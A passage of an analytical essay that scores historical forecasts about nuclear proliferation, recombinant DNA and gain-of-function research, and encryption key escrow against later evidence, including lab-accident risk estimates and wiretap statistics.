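Among countries that pursued a bomb, four of the nine with nuclear power programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. This comparison also depends on how North Korea is classified, because an international consortium briefly began building a power reactor there. If North Korea counts as having had a power programme, the success rates are 50 percent for countries with programmes and 29 percent for those without.

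These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect. Four cases in 780 country-years are compatible with a true yearly chance anywhere from about 0.14 to 1.3 percent, a range that runs from below the rate for other countries to six times that rate. Miller acknowledges that the tests are weak, but argues that a strong effect should have produced large positive estimates, and most of his were small and negative.

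Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. It attracts attention from spies and inspectors, and most countries depend on a few foreign suppliers for reactors and fuel. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence estimates of weapons programmes and found that only about a third were accurate. The agencies underestimated weapons programmes in 15 percent of cases where the country had a power programme and in 52 percent where it didn't. Countries pursuing a bomb were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had a power programme.

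Iraq shows the danger of watching only power plants. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor fairly soon. Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium instead, and was probably a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann studied nuclear cooperation agreements and Miller studied power programmes. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A country with trained scientists and a research reactor gains useful knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign fuel for its electricity. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, though Miller counts India among the countries with a power programme. It seems likely that research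 help raised the risk in some countries, while power plants under strict controls raised it little or not at all. But Fuhrmann also found a higher risk after agreements on nuclear power, so some disagreement remains.

Many of those controls exist because people feared that civil technology would spread the bomb. After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 the United States began requiring customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Miller calls the old warning partly a "self-defeating prophecy." The record of Atoms for Peace is mixed, because it helped India build a bomb but also gave suppliers a way to stop other countries from building one.

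### Would more nuclear powers mean more peace?

Kennedy assumed that more nuclear powers would make the world more dangerous. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz disagreed in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. He argued that a government needs only a few bombs to make an attack on it too risky, and that new nuclear powers would become cautious for the same reason as the old ones. He thought accidents, unstable governments and attacks on new arsenals were each a minor problem. He wanted the bomb to spread slowly, so that countries had time to adapt.

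Scott Sagan debated Waltz in a 1995 book. Sagan's work on false alarms had made him doubt that armies handle nuclear weapons safely, and he argued that the organisations that control the weapons don't always act in their country's interest. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it completes a bomb, neglect to protect their own weapons from a first strike, or hide accidents. He expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear powers, especially those with weak civilian control of the army.

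Countries have attacked their rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that governments were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use the bomb, and that fear of retaliation did not deter them. This supports Sagan's warning about the period before a country has a working arsenal, whereas Waltz's main claim was about what happens afterwards.

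Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compared pairs of countries that both had nuclear weapons. Moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the chance of a military dispute. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so the finding could be consistent with fewer major wars. But it suggests that secure arsenals don't make rivals cautious in general.

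The argument for the bomb is also weaker for regional rivals than for great powers, because the wars it might prevent are smaller. Suppose two neighbours face a 2 percent yearly chance of a conventional war that would kill 100,000 people. If nuclear weapons remove that chance, but a nuclear war would kill 20 million, the weapons make the neighbours safer only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 1 in 10,000. India and Pakistan have both had the bomb for only a few decades, which is too short a time to tell whether their risk is that low.

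### The predictions scored

| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Bomb without international control: secrecy fails and an arms race follows | Multi-channel | Right |
| 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Nuclear arms race: more dangerous, with war likely | Multi-channel | Open |
| 1953 | Eisenhower | Sharing civil technology under inspection: safer | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
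| 1960 | Snow | Continued arms race: bombs go off within ten years | Single-mechanism | Wrong |
| 1963 | Kennedy | 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s: more dangerous | Reference-class | Averted, but the number was probably too high |
| 1966 | Beaton | Atoms for Peace: more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
| 1981 | Waltz | Slow spread of the bomb: safer | Single-mechanism | Open |
| 1995 | Sagan | Spread of the bomb: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |

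## Genetic engineering and gain-of-function research

India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. In biology, protective work can be even harder to separate from dangerous work, because scientists sometimes create a dangerous organism to learn how to defend against it. They argue that the same threat may arise naturally anyway, and that a sealed laboratory is the safest place to study it first. Critics answer that an accident could release something that would never have arisen naturally.

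### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use it to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would add certain genes to bacteria, including genes from animal viruses and genes for toxins.

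Berg's group wrote in the letter that some of the new molecules could prove hazardous and that nobody yet had the evidence to tell whether they would. Other scientists were more certain. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in 1976 that people could stop splitting the atom, "but you cannot recall a new form of life."

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide when the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed not to do a few kinds of experiment, including some with highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976.

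NIH began to relax the rules within three years. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease, a field with few representatives at Asilomar, concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was too weak to cause an epidemic even with a few added genes. Government scientists then tested the original fear directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

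### Was the alarm false?

The warning about recombinant DNA is easier to judge than most warnings that people heeded, because scientists later dropped most of the precautions and continued the experiments. In more than forty years of work under light rules, no ordinary recombinant DNA experiment is known to have started an epidemic. A few laboratory workers have accidentally infected themselves with engineered strains of the virus in smallpox vaccine, but those infections did not cause outbreaks. The warning was a false alarm for ordinary experiments, since they remained safe for decades without the strict rules of 1976.

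This argument doesn't apply to the experiments that remained under strict control. Nobody knows what would have happened if researchers had freely added genes to the most dangerous pathogens.

The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 also concentrated on new organisms that might escape by accident, and left biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering to make diseases harder to treat. Several of the worst laboratory accidents of the period involved organisms that nobody had engineered. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed one person, and anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people in 1979. The review *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concluded that laboratory accidents pose a small but real danger, and that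 the danger from work on biological weapons is difficult to measure.

Genetic engineering also removed some dangers. Doctors used to treat children who grew too slowly with a hormone taken from corpses, which infected more than 200 of them worldwide with a fatal brain disease. American regulators approved a version made by engineered bacteria in 1985, the year distribution of the old hormone stopped. Engineered clotting factors spared people with haemophilia from relying on donated blood, which had given many of them HIV. But in 1989 a contaminated dietary supplement made with engineered bacteria killed more than thirty people, although the manufacturer had changed its purification process at about the same time, and most investigators did not blame the engineering itself. Recombinant DNA has probably made the world safer so far, but that would change if somebody used it to make a weapon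 that kills on a very large scale.

### The bird flu experiments

"Gain of function" can describe any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, including harmless work on vaccines and cancer treatments. The dispute is about a small number of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease in people.

The debate over gain-of-function research began with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Fouchier calling his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can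 make".

Supporters made three main promises. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams wanted to find genetic signs of adaptation to mammals so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses. Supporters also expected the results to help with vaccines, and they thought governments needed to know whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, which many virologists doubted. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that funded the work, and two colleagues defended it in a December 2011 Washington Post article headlined "A flu virus risk worth taking". NIH later quoted Fauci as saying that the benefit of publishing the papers in full "far outweighs the potential risks."

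Critics feared that the virus might escape, or that somebody might use the published papers to make a weapon. They also doubted that the results would be very useful. In February 2012, *A Plea for Caution* argued that the benefit was limited and would matter only if nature produced a similar virus, while the harm would be enormous if the laboratory virus got out. It argued that the risk of a release would grow with time and with the number of laboratories.

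The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, asked the teams to hold back their papers while it considered the danger. Both papers came out in 2012. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 39 flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. In 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous.

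### The critics' numbers

The most influential estimate came from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They split the risk into two steps.

The estimate multiplied the rate of accidental infections among laboratory workers by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. American records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Simple models put the chance of a global outbreak at between 5 and 60 percent for each infected worker. The result was a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did this work.

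To estimate deaths, they assumed that the new virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world, as past flu pandemics did, and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. With seven billion people, that means roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article originally gave the lower figure as 2 million, but they later corrected it.) The expected toll is therefore about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

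Lipsitch and Inglesby presented this as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often have better containment than average, their staff may be vaccinated, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included other kinds of laboratories, which made the infection rate look too low, and some countries have weaker standards. With only four infections, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent.

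Two other groups started from the same 0.2 percent and considered a research programme of ten laboratories running for ten years. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the chance of at least one infected worker at nearly 20 percent. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, calculated 18 percent:

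1 − (1 − 0.002)^(10 × 10) = 0.18

They also gave a worst case, in which the programme had a 27 percent chance of causing a pandemic, and called for a ban for now. This figure is less trustworthy because its escape rate of 2.4 percent a year came from an early government assessment of the foot-and-mouth virus at a planned livestock disease laboratory in Kansas. That virus is a poor guide to flu, since it infects cattle and can escape in ways other than through an infected worker. The government later cut its estimate to 0.11 percent over the laboratory's 50-year life, but a National Research Council committee found the new figure far too optimistic.

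### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these estimates ignored how his laboratory worked. He began with the same records and multiplied by a factor for each precaution. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below 1 in 70,000 for each worker each year. He assumed that airtight cabinets and other measures made his laboratory at least ten times safer. In his calculation, vaccination and antiviral drugs reduced the figure further, and quarantine would keep an infected worker from meeting more than one person.

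| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year | Less than 1 in 10 million per worker-year |
| The infection spreads | 5 to 60% | At most 0.00025 to 0.003% |
| Both happen | 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year | Less than once in 33 billion years, with ten workers |

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written for NIH, quotes the researcher Daniel Rozell's remark that 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe.

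Some of Fouchier's objections were sound. A laboratory with airtight cabinets should be safer than an average one, and the 60 percent death rate was probably too high because doctors rarely test people with mild infections. But the evidence falls far short of supporting his final figure. Seeing no viral infections in 70,000 worker-years shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 23,000 worker-years. Many of those workers never worked with viruses, so the rate for virologists could be higher still. Critics replied that the 0.2 percent rate already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment in many laboratories, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice.

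His precautions can also fail together. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take the drug nor go into quarantine. In one simulation that Klotz and Sylvester cite, an escape went undetected 5 to 15 percent of the time. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, Fouchier's figure would fall from 33 billion years to about 650 million, even if all his other assumptions were right. The risk would still be tiny, but about fifty times larger. The chance that the whole calculation is wrong matters even more. If there were one chance in a thousand that the critics' lowest estimate was right, the risk would be about once in 10 million years.

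Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. This is probably true, but the research makes the world safer only if it reduces the natural risk by more than the risk it adds. By the critics' figures, ten laboratories would add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to a natural risk of about 3.3 percent a year. If both kinds of pandemic were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent between 3 and 30 percent of the harm from natural pandemics to offset the risk it adds. By Fouchier's figures, almost any benefit would be enough. The economist Matt Clancy has since modelled a similar trade-off for science as a whole.

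### The Gryphon assessment

NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research for NSABB (2016). NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but two Gryphon staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that they lacked the data for this and had compared experiments with each other instead.

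The team found that human error was the largest source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. This weakens Fouchier's calculation, which depends heavily on people following procedures. Yet the team found only one source that measured human error in biological laboratories, so it used error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents or of how many high-containment laboratories it had.

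*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless took an absolute figure from Gryphon's report, a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. It doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include the rest of the world, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 percent. That range runs from about half a percent of the natural rate to about a quarter of it. So the most thorough official study narrowed the dispute but left open whether the research adds a minor risk to the natural one or a serious one.

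The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra federal oversight. The US government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen.

### Did the benefits arrive?

The warning about H5N1 has held up best. Before the ferret experiments, which began to draw attention in 2011, nobody had shown that the virus could spread through the air between mammals. It is less clear that anyone acted on the results. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments, and saw no sign that the results had changed official preparations. At least one prominent sceptic, the virologist Peter Palese, still considered it an open question whether the virus could spread this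 way between people, because ferrets are an imperfect model.

The research has helped surveillance somewhat, as promised. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that researchers now check new H5N1 viruses for the kinds of change the two teams found, and that viruses with such changes get priority for vaccine development. But a change that makes one strain more dangerous can have no effect in a close relative. In 2009 some samples of the new pandemic flu caused concern because they carried a known marker of severe disease, but the marker did not make that virus more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so there was no evidence that lists of dangerous changes improved prediction.

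Surveillance was also too slow to make good use of better warning signs. Lipsitch and Galvani found that most genetic sequences from H5N1 in birds were more than eight months old when they reached the main public database. Even clear warnings did not always lead to action. H7N9, another bird flu, was infecting people in China from 2013 and showed stronger signs of danger than any comparison with a laboratory virus could provide, yet most live bird markets stayed open. The virus infected nearly 1,600 people and killed about 600. Human cases faded after China began vaccinating chickens in 2017.

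In 2018 Sutton proposed an experiment to find out whether changes he had seen in H7N9 would help it spread. After a three-year review, officials refused and allowed him to work only with a weakened strain. The restrictions clearly kept him from learning the answer, which he still doesn't know, though H7N9 has not so far caused a pandemic in which that knowledge might have mattered.

Evidence is weakest for the claim that gain-of-function research helps produce vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani noted that developers had made many vaccines without a detailed understanding of how a virus spreads, and that a laboratory strain might not match the one that eventually emerged. *High Risk Research* (January 2026), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but found no broad agreement that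 it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four said the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments, including for Covid-19, and four disagreed.

That even split is weak evidence for either side. GAO chose the eight to represent a range of views, and most of the journal articles it relied on were commentaries. Its definition also covered any research that could make a microorganism more harmful to people, which is much broader than the H5N1 experiments. One expert cited, as a benefit, that researchers had quickly grown the Covid-19 virus to test a vaccine. People who consider such work useful can still think that making bird flu more contagious was a mistake.

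### The outbreak in cattle

In March 2024, American officials found H5N1 in dairy cows for the first time, and it spread to herds in many states. Gain-of-function research was supposed to prepare them for this kind of event.

Many virologists thought the outbreak showed that the earlier experiments had been useful and that restricting new ones had done harm. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu with one hand*, Seema Lakdawala of Emory University said the old results had helped scientists prepare, and Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan called them blueprints of what to watch for. Richard Webby, who directs a World Health Organization centre on animal flu, believed officials would have understood the virus better if such research had been more widely accepted.

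Lipsitch disagreed. Officials needed to know which animals were infected, which people had been exposed and how ill they became, and he could not think of how gain-of-function studies would answer those questions. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, thought it made no sense to blame a lack of laboratory research when regulators had shown so little interest in the outbreak.

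Events have mostly supported Lipsitch and Evans. The federal government did not order nationwide testing of milk until December 2024, nine months after the first detection, and a lack of experiments did not cause the delay. The virologists were right that H5N1 could establish itself in mammals, although it seems to have spread between cows largely through milking rather than through the air. GAO counted 41 human cases linked to dairy herds by December 2025, and the virus was still not passing easily between people. If it begins to do so, and the changes that surveillance looks for give early warning, surveillance could still prove more useful than it has so far.

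### Accidents and the origin of Covid-19

GAO's written sources contained no illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern, and seven of its eight experts identified none. No one is known to have used the H5N1 papers to make a weapon. This is little evidence for or against the critics' estimates, because if ten laboratories had worked for ten years at an annual risk of 0.01 to 0.1 percent each, the chance of no pandemic would have been between 90 and 99 percent.

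Laboratories have caused outbreaks with natural pathogens, sometimes while trying to prevent outbreaks. Researchers caught SARS in laboratories after the 2003 epidemic ended, and one of those infections spread to other people. Lipsitch and Galvani wrote that the 1977 H1N1 flu probably came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened. Others suspect a vaccine trial.

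The exception among GAO's experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that this kind of research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic. If that is right, the harm from the pandemic outweighs everything else in the dispute.

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and investigators found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. But nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses and grew some of them with less protection than American laboratories used. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, who had collaborated with its researchers, told Congress that this lower level of protection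 was irresponsible and a main reason to take a laboratory escape seriously.

In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover of SARS-CoV-2 from animals to humans. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information needed to assess it. In January 2025 the CIA had judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. Some other American agencies had favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence.

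Even if the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, gain-of-function research would not necessarily be to blame. A researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting samples or growing them. In 2021 most American intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus was not genetically engineered.

If Covid-19 killed about 20 million people, each percentage point of probability that this research caused it corresponds to 200,000 expected deaths, so even small probabilities matter. But Covid vaccines saved millions of lives, so if the research sped them up even slightly, that would be a large benefit. However, the design of the main vaccines came largely from work on a coronavirus surface protein that did not involve making a virus more dangerous.

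Coronavirus researchers had also warned of the danger. In 2015 Baric's team reported that a hybrid virus carrying part of a bat coronavirus could infect human airway cells, and concluded that such viruses might threaten people. But a 2013 study, which GAO did not class as gain-of-function research of concern, had already shown that a natural bat coronavirus could infect human cells. The warning was therefore available without the riskier 2015 experiment, and the world was still badly prepared in 2020.

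### The American funding ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. NIH suspended 40 projects that July. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list of suspended projects because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

The policy came a year later in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine less effective, if this could have "significant negative societal consequences." An independent board must review experiments that might fall under the ban. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such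 results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the earlier suspension continues until the new system is in place.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

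Lipsitch had campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, but he said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive," according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The riskiest experiments were already rare. In December 2024, NIH told Undark that it was funding no studies of the kind covered by its special review. If that was still true in 2026, the ban prevents few dangerous experiments at first, but its vague wording could stop or delay many safer ones.

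The effect on risk also depends on what other countries do. The policy does not yet cover privately funded American research, and Baric has warned that restrictions could push the work to places with weaker rules. If a third of the banned research moved to laboratories with three times the accident risk, the total risk would be the same as before. If most of it stopped, the risk of accidents would fall, but it is unclear how much useful knowledge would be lost.

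### The predictions scored

The verdicts on gain-of-function research are provisional, and better evidence about the origin of Covid-19 could change several of them.

| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Berg and colleagues | Some recombinant DNA experiments: possibly more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Mixed: a false alarm for ordinary experiments, open for the riskiest |
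| 1976 | Chargaff | Recombinant DNA: more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Wrong so far |
| 2011 | Fauci and colleagues | H5N1 experiments: safer | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2012 | Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams | H5N1 experiments: safer, through better surveillance | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
| 2012 | *A Plea for Caution* | H5N1 experiments: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2014 | Lipsitch and Galvani | Such experiments: little practical benefit | Multi-channel | Right so far on vaccines, open on surveillance |
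| 2014 | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Such experiments: more dangerous | Quantitative model | Open |
| 2014 | Klotz and Sylvester | Such experiments: more dangerous | Quantitative model | Open |
| 2015 | Fouchier | Such experiments: safer, with negligible risk | Quantitative model | Open |
| 2026 | US government | Funding ban: safer | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2026 | American Society for Microbiology | Funding ban: more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Open |

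## Encryption

Nearly everyone with a phone uses encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so even the company that carries the message can't read it. Encryption protects drug dealers from the police as effectively as it protects bank customers from thieves.

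Key escrow is meant to let police read encrypted messages without letting thieves read them. A trusted organisation keeps a spare copy of each key and hands it over when a court allows it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key.

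In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a way to use the Clipper chip's strong encryption without letting police decrypt the call. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that police needed to identify the right key, but the receiving chip checked this block with only 16 bits. A computer could therefore find a fake block that passed the check after about 65,000 tries. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* cites such flaws as the reason the government dropped the system, though few people wanted to buy the phones either.

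### The forecasts of the 1990s

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, became the best-known academic defender of Clipper. In *To Tap or Not to Tap* (1993), published a month before the government announced the chip, she warned that systems that police couldn't tap would become "sanctuaries for criminality". She thought the country could eventually face "an increase in major crimes against society".

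FBI director Louis Freeh told senators in 1997 that widespread encryption without spare keys "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism" (*Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*). He agreed that law-abiding people needed strong encryption, but thought that storing spare keys (key escrow) would preserve that benefit in full. His forecast therefore depended only on the loss of surveillance.

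Freeh had little data. Encryption had frustrated 5 FBI wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996, and the share of computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 2 to 7 percent in three years. Freeh also described criminals who had used encryption or been told to, including the Russian spy Aldrich Ames and a terrorist who planned to blow up 11 airliners. But Ames was already in prison, and a jury had convicted the airliner plotters in 1996, partly on evidence from a laptop that Freeh mentioned.

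Two months later, McCullagh (1997) reported in *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow* that law enforcement agents wanted built-in access in every encryption product sold in the United States, "like an airbag in a car". The comparison is poor because an airbag protects the car's buyer, while built-in access mostly protects other people and adds a risk for the buyer.

To check how much harm encryption was doing, Denning and William Baugh, a former FBI official, interviewed investigators in 1997. They estimated that at least 500 criminal cases worldwide had involved encryption and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. In most of the cases they heard about, though, investigators had obtained the key, cracked the code or used other evidence. Denning became less sure that the government should require key escrow.

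In May 1997 eleven cryptographers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern encryption, predicted that built-in access would itself be dangerous. They wrote in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a system built to the government's requirements "will result in substantial sacrifices in security and greatly increased costs".

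They gave several reasons. A spare key creates a second way to read every message, which the user can't see or control. Employees might sell keys, and a store of millions of keys would attract spies. Police wanted access within two hours at any time of day, which would leave little time to check whether a request was genuine. Many systems also delete each key after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Key escrow conflicts with this precaution because the escrow agent has to keep the keys.

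In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages." Its members included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, and most of them received classified briefings. They accepted that police would lose evidence, but they also counted the crimes that encryption would prevent, such as the theft of trade secrets and attacks on banks and telephone networks. They recommended that the government allow every kind of encryption within the United States, try out key escrow on its own communications first, and help police adapt. In *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, Litt (1998) conceded for the Justice Department that encryption could help prevent crime.

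Congress never required key escrow, and in 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting strong encryption. Encryption without built-in access then spread around the world, which made it possible to test the forecasts.

### What happened to wiretaps

For almost twenty years Freeh's forecast looked badly wrong. Police across the United States encountered encryption in only 13 wiretaps in 2015. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) noted that they decrypted two of these. They couldn't read the other 11, which was one fewer than the FBI alone had reported for 1996.

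In April 2016 the messaging service WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users, and other services did the same. In 2025 police encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps, 229 under state orders and 296 under federal ones, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption met | Police could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
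| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 (0.3%) | 11 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 (26%) | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 |

The number of encrypted wiretaps fell between 2024 and 2025, but only because police used fewer wiretaps overall. The 30 percent figure is a minimum, because prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025. If those resembled the others, the share was about 37 percent.

Even that may understate the problem, because an average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, and a detective who knows that a suspect uses an encrypted app has good reason not to ask for one. The number of wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all of the drop was in cases with drugs as the most serious offence, which fell from 3,292 to 887. Drug dealers moving to encrypted apps could explain this, but so could changes in police priorities. The Drug Enforcement Administration went from 1,157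 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, and said it had finished clearing a backlog.

In 2025, police lost roughly 28 to 70 percent of their wiretaps to encryption, depending on how much of the drop in wiretaps since 2015 it caused. If it caused none of the drop, they lost 486 of 1,735 wiretaps. If it caused all of it, they lost about 2,900 of the 4,148 they would otherwise have used. Freeh was therefore right that encryption would take away much of what police could learn from wiretaps, though it took about twenty years.

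### Lost wiretaps and crime

Freeh and Denning also predicted that police would struggle to fight crime as a result, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, or about 3.2 for each wiretap authorised. If reading the 486 encrypted wiretaps had produced arrests at the same rate, police would have made about 1,600 more, or about 9,400 more using the higher estimate of 2,900 wiretaps. American police make several million arrests a year. These numbers understate the importance of wiretaps, because police use them against organised groups that are hard to catch in other ways, but losing some of them is still far from devastating.

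Serious crime did not rise as Denning feared. According to FBI figures, the rate of violent crime fell by about half between 1993 and 2024. Crime might have fallen further without encryption, so the decline doesn't show that encryption was harmless. The share of murders that police solve measures their ability to investigate more directly. It was 66 percent in 1997 and about 60 percent in 2024, but it had been falling since the 1960s, long before criminals had encrypted phones.

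Police also gained new evidence as they lost wiretaps. Phones record where their owners go, companies keep logs of who contacted whom, and many people store unencrypted copies of their messages online. In a 2018 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, police ranked finding out which company held digital evidence as their top difficulty with it.

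Police have also broken into encrypted networks used by criminals. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users, many of them drug traffickers. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran a similar service called Anom, and criminals bought about 12,000 of its phones. These cases support Denning's prediction that criminals would look for channels police couldn't listen to. They also show that criminals who feel safe may write down things they wouldn't have said on an ordinary phone.

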